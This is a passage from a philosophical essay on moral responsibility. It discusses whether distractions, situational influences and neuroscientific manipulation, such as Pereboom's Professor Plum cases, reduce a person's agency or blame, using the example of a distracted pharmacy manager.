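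D. Justin Coates and Philip Swenson (2013) argue that responsibility comes in degrees because responsiveness does. Roughly, a person is more responsible the less her situation would have to change before her mechanism responded to a sufficient reason to act differently. For Fred the agoraphobe, the change would have to be a raging fire. After the slam, the manager would have responded if her colleague had made the same error twice, or if a prescription had caught her eye. Without the slam, she would have responded with no change at all, so the slam reduces her responsiveness, but not by much.

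Nelkin explains differences in blame by how difficult it was for someone to do the right thing. An action can be difficult because it takes effort or because it requires sacrifice. The manager would face the same awkward months after reporting whether or not the door slammed, so her sacrifice is the same. The slam adds only the effort of resuming her train of thought, so on this view it reduces her blame slightly at most.

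Effort may not be a good measure of blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to go to work early or to grade badly written papers, but this hardly excuses people who fail to do so. Its discussion of addiction includes another account of difficulty, from Sripada. A distorted impression can be hard to correct in the sense that people sometimes correct it but often fail to, even if they feel no strain. This account fits the manager's case better, because recovering a forgotten thought takes little effort once people think to look for it, but they often don't.

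Suppose that people in her position recover the thought within an hour after 95% of slammed doors but only 70% of silent shifts of attention, because the noise of a slam alerts them to the interruption. If the real rates were similar to these invented ones, a silent shift would give her a better excuse than a slam would. The excuse would be equally good whether a random fluctuation or somebody's device caused the shift, provided that both kinds of shift were equally hard to notice and correct.

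## Influences the agent would not accept as reasons

The manager hears the door slam and knows that it interrupted her, but psychologists have reported many influences that people do not notice or do not connect with what they do next. Some philosophers think these threaten responsibility much more widely than an occasional lost train of thought does. If finding a coin can determine whether someone helps a stranger, people may often be wrong about why they act as they do. The threat depends partly on whether the experimental results are reliable, and some of the best known have turned out not to be.

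### The experiments and their record

In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones but not others. As each caller walked away, a woman working with them dropped a folder of papers nearby. According to *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975), 88% of the callers who had found a dime helped her, compared with 4% of the others. The philosophers John Doris and Dominic Murphy later wrote that the finders were 22 times more likely to help. Suhler and Churchland quote that figure in *Control* (2009) but dispute what follows from it.

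The experiment had only 41 participants, and the 4% was one person out of 25. If two more of those 25 had helped, the ratio would have dropped from 22 to about 7. Blevins and Terrance Murphy repeated the telephone experiment in 1974 and found that the dime made no difference. In Isen and Levin's second experiment, reported in *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, people who found a dime were more likely to post an apparently lost letter. Weyant and Clark (1976) could not reproduce that result, as they report in *Dimes and Helping*. The dime experiments therefore deserve little weight, but the wider claim that mood affects helping does not depend on them. Schlosser cites a large body of research in which people in a good or bad mood helped more than people in a neutral mood.

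In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary each walked to another building to give a short talk, after hearing that they were late, just on time or had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who were late. Some were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but the topic made no statistically significant difference to whether they helped. With only 40 students split into three groups, the sixfold gap between the first group and the last is only a rough guide to the effect of hurry.

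Doris reports in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* that candidates at the top of the ballot in real elections may gain several percentage points, and cites studies by several research teams. California orders names by a random draw of letters, which creates a natural experiment. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai found in 2008 that being listed first there gave major-party candidates roughly one to three extra points in primaries. In general elections, it significantly helped only minor-party candidates and candidates for nonpartisan offices. Order seems to matter most when a party label does not settle the choice, which fits the finding that shifting people's attention changes their choice between snacks more when they like the snacks about equally.

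Several philosophers, including Pereboom, have appealed to experiments that test whether disgust can change people's moral judgments when it has no bearing on the question. In 2011 Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 people a bitter drink, a sweet one or water, and those given the bitter drink judged wrongdoing more severely. Four years later, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies of disgust and moral judgment. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which would be about a sixth of a point on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5. The effect disappeared when they corrected for positive results being published more often than negative ones. Eleven research groups then repeated the bitter-drink experiment with a total of 1,137 people, and Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported in 2020 that the original result did not replicate.

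Doris argues that his case does not depend on any particular experiment, since he could cite plenty of others if the ballot effect turned out to be illusory. This is reasonable if the experiments fail for unrelated reasons. But small samples and selective publication affect whole fields, so each failure gives some reason to doubt similar findings that nobody has retested. Even effects that replicate tend to shrink to about half the size first reported, according to FORRT's *Replications & Reversals*, an online collection of repeated studies. Still, it is hard to believe that all such influences are illusory, and Doris's argument requires only that some of them are real.

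### Doris's sceptical argument

In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), Doris calls a cause of someone's behaviour a defeater if she would not accept it as a reason for that behaviour were she aware of it. For example, a voter who learned that she had chosen a candidate because his name came first on the list would not give that as a reason for her vote. Doris counts only causes that belong in a reasonably complete psychological explanation of what someone did. The slammed door seems to be a defeater, since it explains why the manager stopped thinking about the patients, and she would not offer it as a reason for keeping quiet.

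The argument concerns morally responsible agency, which requires more than the capacity to act intentionally. It is therefore compatible with the voter having marked her ballot on purpose.

1. If a defeater is among the causes of a piece of behaviour, the behaviour is not an exercise of morally responsible agency.
2. Anyone who cannot confidently rule out a defeater is not justified in treating the behaviour as an exercise of such agency.
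3. For any given action, nobody can confidently rule one out.
4. So nobody is ever justified in treating an action as an exercise of morally responsible agency.

Step 2 requires moral confidence, because blame and punishment are burdens that it is unjust to impose on people who do not deserve them. Doris therefore asks whether someone who blamed another person would have done wrong if evidence of a defeater emerged later. This is a fairer demand than certainty, and it suggests that the confidence people need should depend on what they intend to do, since a colleague's reproach does far less damage than a prison sentence.

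In step 3, Doris makes no claim about how often defeaters occur, and he thinks nobody knows. Suppose 50 of every 100 voters would choose a candidate if her name came second, and 53 choose her when it comes first. At least three of the 53 must have voted for her because of her position. The totals don't identify them, so the chance that ballot order made the difference for any one of the 53 is at least about one in eighteen. One might object that we can learn nothing about individuals from group averages. Doris replies that his argument relies on this very uncertainty.

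A claim about whether we are justified in attributing responsible agency differs from a claim that agency is absent. If, in the same example, the ballot order tipped exactly three of the 53 voters and no other defeater was at work, then the remaining 50 exercised responsible agency when they voted for the candidate. The sceptic can accept this and still say that nobody who picks out one of the 53 is entitled to assume that she is among the 50. He would be equally unjustified in telling that voter that she is among the three. His argument therefore does not support moving from "we cannot be sure that she was responsible" to "she was not responsible".

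May (2018), in *A Limited Skeptical Threat*, argues that Doris must choose between two arguments. The first works like scepticism about the external world, in which the mere possibility of an evil demon is supposed to undermine knowledge. It needs no experiments, because imagination can supply the possibilities. The second claims that arbitrary factors really do drive most behaviour, which would take much stronger evidence than Doris has. Doris can take a position between these two. He says the experiments make defeaters a "live" hypothesis, which relevant experts take seriously on good evidence, whereas nobody has evidence of a demon. A fair-minded person can ignore demons when she blames someone, but she may have to take account of a one-in-eighteen chance of a mistake. Whether that chance is high enough to make blame unjust is a further question. Doris considers odds of one in a hundred,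 a thousand or ten thousand without settling on a threshold, because he thinks the true frequency is unknown.

### Causes that tip a decision

Step 1 is open to doubt because a cause can change a decision without replacing the agent's reasons. Schlosser makes this point about mood. The experiments show that a good or bad mood makes people more likely to help, but not that they help only because of the mood. They may help partly because helping is a good thing to do, and the mood may strengthen their motivation to act for that reason.

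A voter's choice can work similarly. Suppose that her reasons give the first candidate on the ballot 9.8 points and his rival 10, and that being listed first adds 0.3. She votes for the first candidate, by 10.1 to 10. Without the added 0.3, she would have voted for the rival. But if she had seen no merit in the first candidate, he would have had only 0.3 points, and she would not have voted for him. His position explains why she chose him over his rival, while her reasons explain why she was willing to support him and why the decision was close.

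A sceptic could answer that voting consists in choosing one candidate over another, so the position explains exactly what we would hold her responsible for. This answer has some force, but it would be strange to conclude that she did not act on her reasons when they provided almost all the support for the option she chose. She also lost very little by her own standards, since she preferred the rival by only 0.2.

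The manager's case is harder. The slam brought a different reason to the front of her mind rather than strengthening one she was already inclined to act on, and her two options were close only in how strongly they attracted or repelled her, not in importance. Still, she acted for a reason she would recognise. Doris himself allows that a man who eats a doughnut against his better judgment exercises agency, because the man wants the pleasure and is often willing to treat pleasure as a reason. The manager likewise often treats avoiding a painful scene as a reason, for instance when she decides whom to sit beside at lunch. So a defeater and an acceptable, if poor, reason both helped cause her silence. Step 1 implies that the defeater cancels the reason, but the definition of a defeater doesn't explain why it should.

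Doris also thinks that ballot order is a problem for theories based on reasons-responsiveness, since the imagined voter responds to something that is not a reason. Defenders of those theories can reply that she had the capacity to respond to reasons but did not use it properly this time. Doris gives this reply some support when he says that people could probably ignore the order of names fairly easily once someone pointed it out.

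Schlosser gives a similar reply to an older, much-cited experiment. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to prefer the pair on the far right, and when asked why, they talked about its quality. Schlosser points out that identical stockings offer no good reason to prefer any pair, so people who had to explain their choice could only invent an explanation. An experiment with clear differences in quality would better test whether position can override a reason.

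Schlosser also cites evidence that reasons influence conduct. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran analysed 49 studies in which researchers gave people good reasons to exercise, wear a seat belt, stop smoking or make a similar change. The reasons had a medium-to-large effect on people's intentions, and the changes in intention had a small-to-medium effect on their behaviour. This counts against the idea that people only ever invent reasons after acting, though it does not show that reasons were decisive in any one person's case. Schlosser concedes that most people respond to reasons less well than they like to think, and that it is hard to correct for an influence without knowing when it is operating.

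### Small effects and rare ones

May argues that influences on people's choices tend to be either substantial or arbitrary, but not commonly both. Hurry has a large effect, but it isn't clearly arbitrary, since a seminarian who walked past a man in distress could give the reason, perhaps a poor one, that people were waiting for him. Disgust is arbitrary, but its effect on moral judgment is tiny or absent. Feeling queasy might make someone think stealing slightly worse than she otherwise would, but most people refrain from embezzling because they think it is wrong. May treats pictures of watching eyes, which reportedly make people cheat less, as neither arbitrary nor substantial. They may remind people of reasons to be honest, and one analysis of 25 studies found that their effect was small and soon faded.

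Ballot order is a better example for Doris because it is plainly arbitrary and can decide an election. But it does this by changing a few votes in a hundred, so its influence on the average voter is weak.

Suhler and Churchland defend human control differently, arguing that a person is in control if the relevant parts of the brain are intact and the chemicals that regulate them stay within a normal range. Terror or severe shock can push those chemicals out of range, but finding a dime or seeing a litter-strewn street does not. They add that many of the effects concern choices incidental to what someone is doing, such as whether to pick up a piece of litter, and that people pursuing an important goal hold on to it well. When they are interrupted, thoughts of the goal keep returning until they can resume it.

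If so, the manager's thoughts of the patients should tend to come back, provided that reporting the error had become her goal and not just one of her options. The biological criterion helps less, since a voter with a healthy brain can still choose a candidate because his name came first, and Doris never claimed that the voter's brain had malfunctioned. The criterion separates ordinary distraction from breakdown, which matters for excuses based on panic or illness, but it does not identify the decisions in which a defeater made the difference.

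Fowers, Anderson and Lang (2018), in *On properly characterizing moral agency*, object that Doris concentrates on situations and neglects lasting differences between people. An average effect may come mostly from those who care little about the matter, while people with firmer moral commitments are rarely affected. Doris (2018), in *Collaborating agents*, considers whether individual differences weaken the sceptical challenge, and maintains that it is more serious than his more confident critics allow. The objection does suggest how one might rule out a defeater in practice. Colleagues who have watched the manager report errors for ten years, amid all sorts of distractions, know much more about her than an experimenter knows about a stranger leaving a telephone booth. They still cannot be certain that nothing tipped a particular decision, but Doris's standard does not require that.

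Doris also warns against dismissing small effects. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Psychologists commonly count 0.1 as small. Doris cites correlations of 0.02 between taking aspirin regularly and a reduced risk of heart attack, and 0.08 between smoking and lung cancer within 25 years. Doctors take both seriously because, across a large population, such effects save or end many lives. An arbitrary influence with an equally small effect must likewise change some people's decisions.

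The comparison with smoking supports the claim that small effects matter to somebody. It does not show that they matter to everyone, or that they make people less responsible for decisions the effects did not change. A smoker who never develops cancer has still run a risk, but a voter whom ballot order would not have swayed is no less responsible for their vote because it swayed someone else.

### How small influences add up

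Doris goes further and suggests that many arbitrary influences may affect any decision at once, so that their combined effect is large even though each is small. Whether they add up depends on whether they push the decision in the same direction.

Suppose that 100 influences act on the manager while she decides. Each has a strength of 1 and pushes her, independently and with equal probability, towards reporting or towards silence. Most of them cancel out. The total averages zero with a standard deviation of 10, the square root of 100, so the net push is typically about 10 in either direction. If all 100 push towards silence, the net push is 100.

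Whether a push of 10 matters depends on how far ahead one option already is. If the manager's reasons put reporting ahead by 5, the random influences will reverse her decision about 31% of the time. If the lead is 15, they will reverse it about 7% of the time, and if it is 30, about 0.1% of the time. Influences that all push towards silence will reverse it every time, even if the lead is 90. Doris is therefore right that many small influences can overturn a close decision, but they will very rarely overturn a clear one unless they tend to push in the same direction.

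Influences can produce a strong bias even if they don't all push the same way. If each has a 60% chance of pushing towards silence, the total will average 20 in that direction. Averaged over 100 similar decisions, purely random influences typically come to only about 1 per decision, while the biased ones still come to about 20. Someone reviewing the manager's record would therefore see her own priorities reflected in it if the influences were random, but a marked tilt towards silence if they were biased. A steady bias is also easier to discover and correct than random influences are. An election office that learns that the first name on the ballot has an advantage can rotate the names, but nobody can write a rule against whatever noise will happen to interrupt the manager next.

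Influences are not always independent. Hunger, a bad night's sleep and an argument at home may all lower the manager's mood, and if low mood makes her avoid conflict, they will all push her towards silence. Their combined effect will then be closer to that of influences that all push one way than to that of influences that push in random directions. An influence can also be consistent across people at one time but vary over a person's life. Being listed first on the ballot helps a candidate, so it pushes all of that day's voters the same way. If officials draw the order at random for each election, it will favour different parties over a voter's lifetime.

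This cancelling does not correct any individual decision. Suppose that random influences reverse ten of the manager's decisions over her career, five towards silence and five towards reporting. She makes as many reports as she would have made without them. But five colleagues whom she would have reported go on working unchecked, and the five extra reports about other people do not help those colleagues' patients. The average push shrank over many decisions because opposite pushes cancelled, but each decision still received a push, typically of about 10.

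People blame her for staying silent on one occasion rather than for her overall record. Because the influences are irregular, her decisions still follow her reasons over the years, which is good evidence that she has kept her general capacity to respond to danger. But this cannot show that she had a fair chance to use that capacity on the afternoon when the door slammed. Whether she did depends on how large the disturbance was compared with the margin by which her reasons had favored reporting, and on whether she had time to recover.

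### Agency without accurate self-knowledge

Doris rejects the sceptical conclusion. He thinks it follows only if responsible agency requires what he calls accurate reflection, in which a person correctly identifies the desires and beliefs that bear on her decision, decides in light of them and acts accordingly. Psychological research suggests that people often fail to do this. Doris therefore drops the requirement and keeps the ordinary assumption that normal adults are usually responsible for what they do intentionally.

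In its place he proposes that people exercise responsible agency when their behaviour expresses their values. A value, in his sense, is a fairly strong and lasting desire that a person treats as decisive in making her plans and is willing to cite in defending them. She need not know that she has it. A man may sincerely believe that he made a cruel remark only to be honest, when he really wanted to be cruel. Others may still hold him responsible, because the remark expressed what he wanted.

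Vargas (2018), in *Reflectivism, Skepticism, and Values*, describes Doris as treating agency as a product of social and collaborative practices rather than of accurate private reflection. On this view, conversation can help a person live by her values even if she understands herself poorly. The manager might tell a friend that she kept quiet because the evidence against her colleague was thin. The friend might remind her that she had no doubts on Monday and ask what she was afraid of. She might then write the report, even though neither of them thought of the door.

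This is a plausible answer to the finding that people misunderstand their own motives, but it is less clear that it answers the argument from defeaters. Being wrong about one's motive is different from being moved by something that isn't a motive. The cruel man's remark expresses something he values, but when a vote depends on the order of names, that dependence expresses none of the voter's values. Doris could say that the vote still expresses the voter's values because they account for most of her support for the candidate. That reply is sensible, but it gives up step 1, because it allows a defeater and responsible agency to occur together.

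In *Why Value Values?*, Murray objects that Doris's theory, like Angela Smith's, has trouble explaining responsibility for mistakes and forgetfulness. The manager's case raises this problem too. Her silence may express her wish for a quiet life if she gives that wish a role in her plans and would defend it. If she is instead ashamed of the wish and would never defend it, she resembles the guilty smoker who gives in to a craving, whose behaviour Doris does not count as self-directed. Doris might then have to excuse her whether or not a door had slammed. Murray's vigilance account avoids this result because it does not depend on what her silence expressed.

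## When outside interference stops an action from being the agent's own

The voter in Doris's example marks her ballot on purpose, and Doris does not deny this. An interference would do more damage if it stopped a person's behaviour from being an intentional action at all. If that happened to the manager, she would not have made a decision, so there would be little point in asking how much control she had over it. Philosophers of action have studied how this could happen, mostly by thinking about accidents.

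### The climber

According to the causal theory of action, an action is intentional only if the right mental states cause it in the right way. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, explains that the theory requires a cause because people often have several reasons that would justify what they did, and only a causal link separates the reasons they acted on from rationalisations. If the manager kept quiet only because she dreaded a scene, she is rationalising when she says she did it for the sake of her colleague's children.

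The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude cases like one Donald Davidson described in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused his hands to open and gave him a reason to open them, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this causal deviance.

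A causal chain can also go astray after the person has acted. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that the gunman at least fired his gun intentionally, whereas the climber did nothing intentionally under any description, and so did not act. John Bishop calls cases like the climber's basic deviance. This kind of deviance matters for the manager because the question is whether she decided anything, not whether her decision had the effects she expected.

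### Sensitivity to what the agent has in mind

One common repair to the theory requires behaviour to be sensitive to the content of the agent's reasons and intentions, so that if she had intended something slightly different, she would have done something slightly different. Suppose the climber had wanted to let go slowly, or only after shouting a warning. If he had been acting, he would have let go that way, but a spasm of nerves would have opened his hands in the same way whatever he intended. Many defenders of the theory add, as Buckareff notes, that an intention must keep guiding the movement after starting it.

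Sensitivity concerns how closely the behaviour follows the reasons and intentions the agent actually has. It differs from the reasons-responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza require, which depends on whether other reasons would have led to another action.

Davidson doubted that anyone could say precisely what the right way of causing an action is, and Keil defends his pessimism. There is no natural distinction between normal and deviant causal chains, since both obey the same laws. Requiring that an action go as planned isn't enough either, because plans leave out many details and events nearly always depart from them a little. These objections show that the boundary is hard to draw, and some cases will be unclear, such as that of a nervous man whose hand shakes as he deliberately tips over a glass, but the objections don't make the climber's case unclear.

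The manager's silence raises a further problem because it results from a decision. If she can intentionally decide to stay silent only by first intending to decide on silence, she must have made up her mind before she decides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele's solution is that she intends beforehand only to settle the question, and she carries out that intention whichever way she decides. The slam interrupts her, but she returns to the question and settles it.

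Her decision also depends on the details of the concern she now has in mind. If she had dreaded only a face-to-face interview, she might have sent a written report. If she had feared only that her colleague would find out who reported him, she might have made the report anonymously. The slam changed which concern she reasoned from, but her decision still depended on that concern.

Magill gives an example in which wandering attention has a larger effect. Someone feels a cramp coming on and plans to step up and down on the bottom stair. Then she starts thinking about an unrelated problem and finds herself halfway up the staircase. She never planned to climb it, but her legs did not move involuntarily, and Magill thinks she climbed intentionally. If so, the manager surely decides intentionally too, since she reaches her decision to stay silent by reasoning.

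The same slam could take away her agency if it acted at a different point. Suppose she has typed the report and is tempted to delete it. The door slams, she flinches, and her finger hits the delete key. She half wanted this, but she would have hit the same key if she had longed to send the report, so she did not delete it intentionally. The noise need not be any louder or longer than in the original story.

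### Routes through a second agent

A person's behaviour can be sensitive to her intentions and still not be her action if it is sensitive only because someone else makes it so. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides, on one occasion, to produce exactly the nerve impulses that will carry them out. If the man intends to raise his left arm slowly, it rises slowly, but many philosophers deny that he raises it.

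Bishop coined the word "heteromesial" for causal routes that run from one person's intention to the matching behaviour through someone else's intentional actions. He argues that the route in Peacocke's case goes wrong because the neurophysiologist alone decides how the man's body will move, even if he adopts a policy of always matching the man's intentions.

Myles Brand thinks every such route destroys agency. Bishop and Buckareff make exceptions for help that serves the agent's own aims. Buckareff thinks a brain prosthesis leaves its owner's agency intact because the device has no aims of its own. He thinks scientists could also help a person without destroying his agency if they pledged always to enable him to do what he wants, although they would then share responsibility for what he did.

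A pledge preserves agency while a policy does not, and the difference has to lie in what would happen if the helper and the agent disagreed. Suppose a nurse steadies a patient's trembling hand as he signs a form. The signature is his if she would stop as soon as he tried to stop, but it is at least partly hers if she would keep pushing the pen anyway, even if he never tries to stop.

Magill similarly distinguishes two neuroscientists. The first makes a person act on a desire that her training and habits would not have led her to act on. This cuts her behaviour off from her character, and Magill suggests calling it "quasi-acting". The second takes account of how she normally responds and makes her do exactly what she would have done anyway, so her past habits still have their usual effect, though by an unusual route.

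### Plum and the neuroscientists

Pereboom described a much more thorough intervention in his 2001 book *Living Without Free Will*. Demetriou (2010) quotes the case at length in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*. Neuroscientists have created Professor Plum and control him with radio-like technology, "directly producing his every state from moment to moment". Just before he starts to reason about his situation, they press a series of buttons that make his reasoning selfish, and he decides to kill Ms White.

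Pereboom designed Plum to meet the conditions that leading compatibilists set for control. No irresistible desire drives Plum. The murder is in character, because the scientists often make him reason selfishly. He wants to have the desire he acts on. He would have chosen differently in some situations where his selfish reasons were different, and he usually follows moral reasons when the selfish ones are weak. If Plum is still not responsible, those conditions are not enough for responsibility. Pereboom uses the case to begin a longer argument against compatibilism.

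Demetriou finds a conflict in the description of Plum's case, in which the scientists produce his every state, yet he is supposed to regulate his own behaviour. She considers several ways the scientists and Plum might both play a causal role in what he does.

- Plum's own states are enough to produce the murder, and so are the scientists' signals. He would then have killed White without them, so he seems to have enough control to be responsible.
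- The scientists pass signals between his states without altering them, as a prosthesis would. He still seems to regulate himself.
- They alter the signals, so that he thinks and does things his earlier states would not have led to. The scientists then regulate him.
- Neither contribution is enough alone. What matters then is whether the scientists make him do what he would have done without them or something else.

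This gives compatibilists a reply to each version. If Plum still regulates his own conduct, they can say he is responsible, which McKenna calls a hard-line reply. If the scientists regulate it, compatibilists can give a soft-line reply, agreeing that he is not responsible and saying what he lacks. Demetriou thinks that in that case he lacks agency itself.

An incompatibilist could answer that Plum lacks control only because his behaviour is causally determined, as everyone's is if determinism is true. Demetriou replies that Plum's brain states are caused differently. In an ordinary person in a deterministic world, each brain state helps to cause the next. In Plum, the scientists cause each state in turn, and no state causes another. The states are like frames of a film, where the picture of a flying ball does not cause the later picture of a broken window. Demetriou calls this suppressive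 manipulation, and doubts that such a series of states counts as reasoning.

She therefore revises her first verdict on the scientists who change nothing. If they choose each of Plum's states for their own reasons, he is not an agent, even if those states happen to be exactly the ones he would have had anyway. He can be an agent only if his own states cause them to press the buttons they press. This fits the nurse example, in which the signature is the signer's own only if his efforts govern the nurse's.

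Demetriou makes a strong case about a man whose every state comes from outside. But she also argues that the scientists undermine Plum's self-regulation whenever they make him act differently from how he would have acted without them. That claim is too broad, since a draught also makes the manager act differently. A better test is how the causes are arranged, and by that test the manager is still an agent after the slam. The noise turns her attention to the awkward scene, but from then on each of her thoughts helps to cause the next. Demetriou says that Case 1 cannot describe a single momentary intervention, because the scientists act on Plum from moment to moment.

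### Buckareff's argument

Buckareff extends the charge to a later version of the case, in which the scientists press one button just before Plum deliberates and so ensure that he will decide to kill White. He argues that this has the same structure as Peacocke's example. In both, one person intends to do something, and others detect the intention in his brain and then act on his brain, knowing that this will produce the outcome they want. Peacocke's man intends to move his arm, while Plum intends to make up his mind. Plum's intention leads to his decision through the scientists' intentions, so Buckareff concludes that Plum does not intentionally decide to kill White.

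One objection is that Plum and the scientists have different intentions, since Plum wants only to settle the question and the scientists want a murder. Buckareff replies with an example in which Maria intends to give money to Oxfam, and Mary, a neuroscientist, intervenes to ensure that Maria gives to some famine relief organisation. Their intentions also differ, but he thinks the donation still comes about by a deviant route.

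Buckareff's argument rests on a theory of agency with two conditions. The agent must start the process by forming an intention in response to reasons, and then guide it until she has carried out the intention. Plum meets the first condition when he sets out to make up his mind. He fails the second because the scientists make him weigh his reasons in the way that produces the result they want. Buckareff holds that adding the scientists' powers turns the process into a different kind of process, just as an antidote turns a poisoning into a failed poisoning. Determinism alone adds no such outside power, so an ordinary person in a deterministic world can meet both conditions.

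The comparison with Peacocke's case is weak because his neurophysiologist replaces the whole link between an intention and a movement. The button gives selfish reasons more weight, but Plum still has to reason from them. If he learned that White's death would ruin him, his selfishness would give him a reason to spare her. So his decision seems to depend on the content of his reasons in a way that the climber's loosened grip did not. One can still say that Plum decided to kill, even if the scientists took away the control that responsibility requires.

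### One push and two slams

The manager's device gives a single pulse that shifts her attention, and she can still recover the thought she lost. Whoever set it up hopes she will stay silent but cannot be sure. Buckareff's argument repeatedly appeals to the scientists' power to guarantee what they want, so on a strict reading it does not apply to her case.

But he also says it would make no difference if the scientists merely made Plum's decision more likely. On this looser reading, other people undermine Plum's agency when their powers to carry out their plans are at work in the process. Even a weak push from the device would then stop the manager's decision from being her own action, and a deliberate slam might do the same.

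This is hard to believe in the case of the slam. The noise is the same whether a draught or the scheming colleague causes it, and so are her thoughts afterwards. It would be strange if she decided to stay silent in one case but made no decision in the other. People also often arrange what others notice. If a colleague leaves a patient's photograph on her desk, hoping that she will report the error, her report is no less her own action.

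Buckareff can avoid this result because his argument concerns direct manipulation of the brain. He says that someone who becomes more selfish on learning that the home team lost is responding to his surroundings and can still guide his own deliberation. He adds that nobody has intervened to secure an outcome in that case, though somebody has in the case of the deliberate slam. Still, the manager hears the noise and goes back to the question herself, so his reason for exempting the fan mostly applies to her too.

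If he responds this way, another person's intention destroys agency only if that person also has direct access to the agent's brain and, on the strict reading, the power to ensure the result. The colleague who slams the door has neither. The person behind the device has access to her brain but cannot ensure her silence.

Direct access may matter less than persistence. Suppose the colleague watches the manager through a window and slams the door every time she seems to be thinking of the patients again. Buckareff observes that in Plum's case any feedback in the process leads back to the scientists. Similarly, whenever the manager corrects her course, her colleague undoes the correction, using only sounds she hears. She may still choose silence intentionally, out of dread, but her concern for the patients can no longer affect the choice.

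### Taking over and disturbing

Suppose her deliberation lasts ten minutes and has twenty steps, ending with the decision. A draught or a single pulse replaces one step, say the eighth. She then has eleven more thoughts before she decides, any of which could remind her of the patients. Scientists like Plum's would replace all twenty steps. The watchful colleague might replace only five, but these replacements would be spread over the whole ten minutes, and each would remove the same consideration.

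The longer an interference lasts and the more steps it replaces, the less the agent's own states can usually shape the result. But a device that replaced only the twentieth step, by putting the intention to stay silent directly into her brain, would act as briefly as the pulse and replace no more steps. The decision still would not be hers, because her nineteen earlier thoughts would have no effect on it. She could make the silence her own only afterwards, by reconsidering and choosing not to report.

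## Whether one deliberate interference removes responsibility

A single interference early in someone's deliberation usually leaves the decision to her. Pereboom accepts this, but he argues that some such interferences can still remove her responsibility for what she decides. He uses the example of a murder to argue that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible in the basic-desert sense.

### The button

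A team of neuroscientists can act on Professor Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts considering whether to kill Ms White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. Without the button, his reasoning would not have been egoistic enough for him to kill her. De Marco and Cyr quote a recent version in which the scientists use optogenetics, a technique for controlling nerve cells with light.

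Plum often reasons selfishly without interference, and he still meets the compatibilist conditions that Pereboom included in the original case. The scientists no longer produce all of his states, so the new version largely avoids Demetriou's doubt that he is an agent.

The button is Case 1 of Pereboom's four-case argument against compatibilism.

1. In Case 1, Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists set, yet he is not responsible for deciding to kill White.
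2. In Case 2, scientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would reason selfishly and kill White in just these circumstances. Nothing relevant to responsibility has changed, so he is not responsible here either.
3. In Case 3, his family and community trained him to be equally selfish when he was too young to resist. Again nothing relevant has changed.
4. In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws of nature lead him to the same decision. Again nothing relevant has changed.
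5. The best explanation of why Plum is not responsible in any of these cases is that factors beyond his control causally determine his decision.
6. If determinism is true, such factors determine everyone's decisions, so nobody is responsible and compatibilism is false.

An obvious objection is that other people shape Plum's decision in the first three cases but not in the fourth. Pereboom answers by imagining a machine that came into existence by chance and does to Plum exactly what the scientists do. Matheson thinks this extra case matters more than step 5 (*In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, 2015). If Plum is not responsible when the machine acts on him, the scientists' involvement was never essential to the verdict, and nothing prevents us from extending that verdict to Case 4. But someone who excused Plum because the scientists were using him may no longer want to excuse him when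 the machine acts on him instead.

### The home team's defeat

Pereboom needs Plum to be an agent whose reasoning is his own. Otherwise compatibilists could excuse him without giving up any of their view, by saying that he fails one of their conditions. To show that the button doesn't take away Plum's agency or his ownership of his reasoning, Pereboom compares it with ordinary good or bad news. Someone who behaves badly after hearing that the home team lost is still an agent whose reasoning is his own. Fischer has argued that responsibility does not "hang on a thread", and a compatibilist who thought that every momentary influence removed people's agency or ownership would be committed to saying that it does.

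We can call this the resilience premise. Pereboom also cites studies of disgust, which have not held up well, but the premise doesn't depend on them. Almost everyone has been short with somebody after a bad phone call, and nobody concludes that the call made them not responsible for what they said.

Pereboom also claims that the button removes Plum's responsibility, which needs separate support. The comparison with bad news cannot support this claim because, as Pereboom notes, people commonly hold someone responsible for what he does in a bad mood. Pereboom relies instead on the intuition that increasing Plum's selfishness in this way excuses Plum, which he expects many readers to share. A reader can therefore accept the resilience premise and still reject step 1.

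In the story of the pharmacy manager, too, the resilience premise implies that she acts as an agent, through her own reasoning, when she stays silent, whether a draught slams the door or a device sends a pulse into her brain. But the premise doesn't settle whether she is to blame for her silence.

### Fifteen units of egoism

Fischer worried that readers would imagine Plum in the grip of an irresistible impulse, whatever Pereboom stipulated. Pereboom responded by adding numbers to the case. The scientists calculate that Plum's egoistic reasoning must have a strength of at least 15 units to guarantee that he decides to kill White in his exact circumstances. They induce exactly 15 because extra units are expensive. If Plum had just learned of an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units to guarantee the murder, and with only 15 he would have spared her.

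An irresistible impulse would presumably have made Plum kill White even if Plum had received a pay rise. Pereboom argues that, by Fischer's own standards, Plum could resist an impulse that would not have made him kill in such a similar situation. He also thinks the example shows that Plum has guidance control, the kind Fischer requires for responsibility. With the pay rise, Plum would have had sufficient reason to spare White, and he would have recognised it and acted on it, using the same process of practical reasoning that actually led him to kill.

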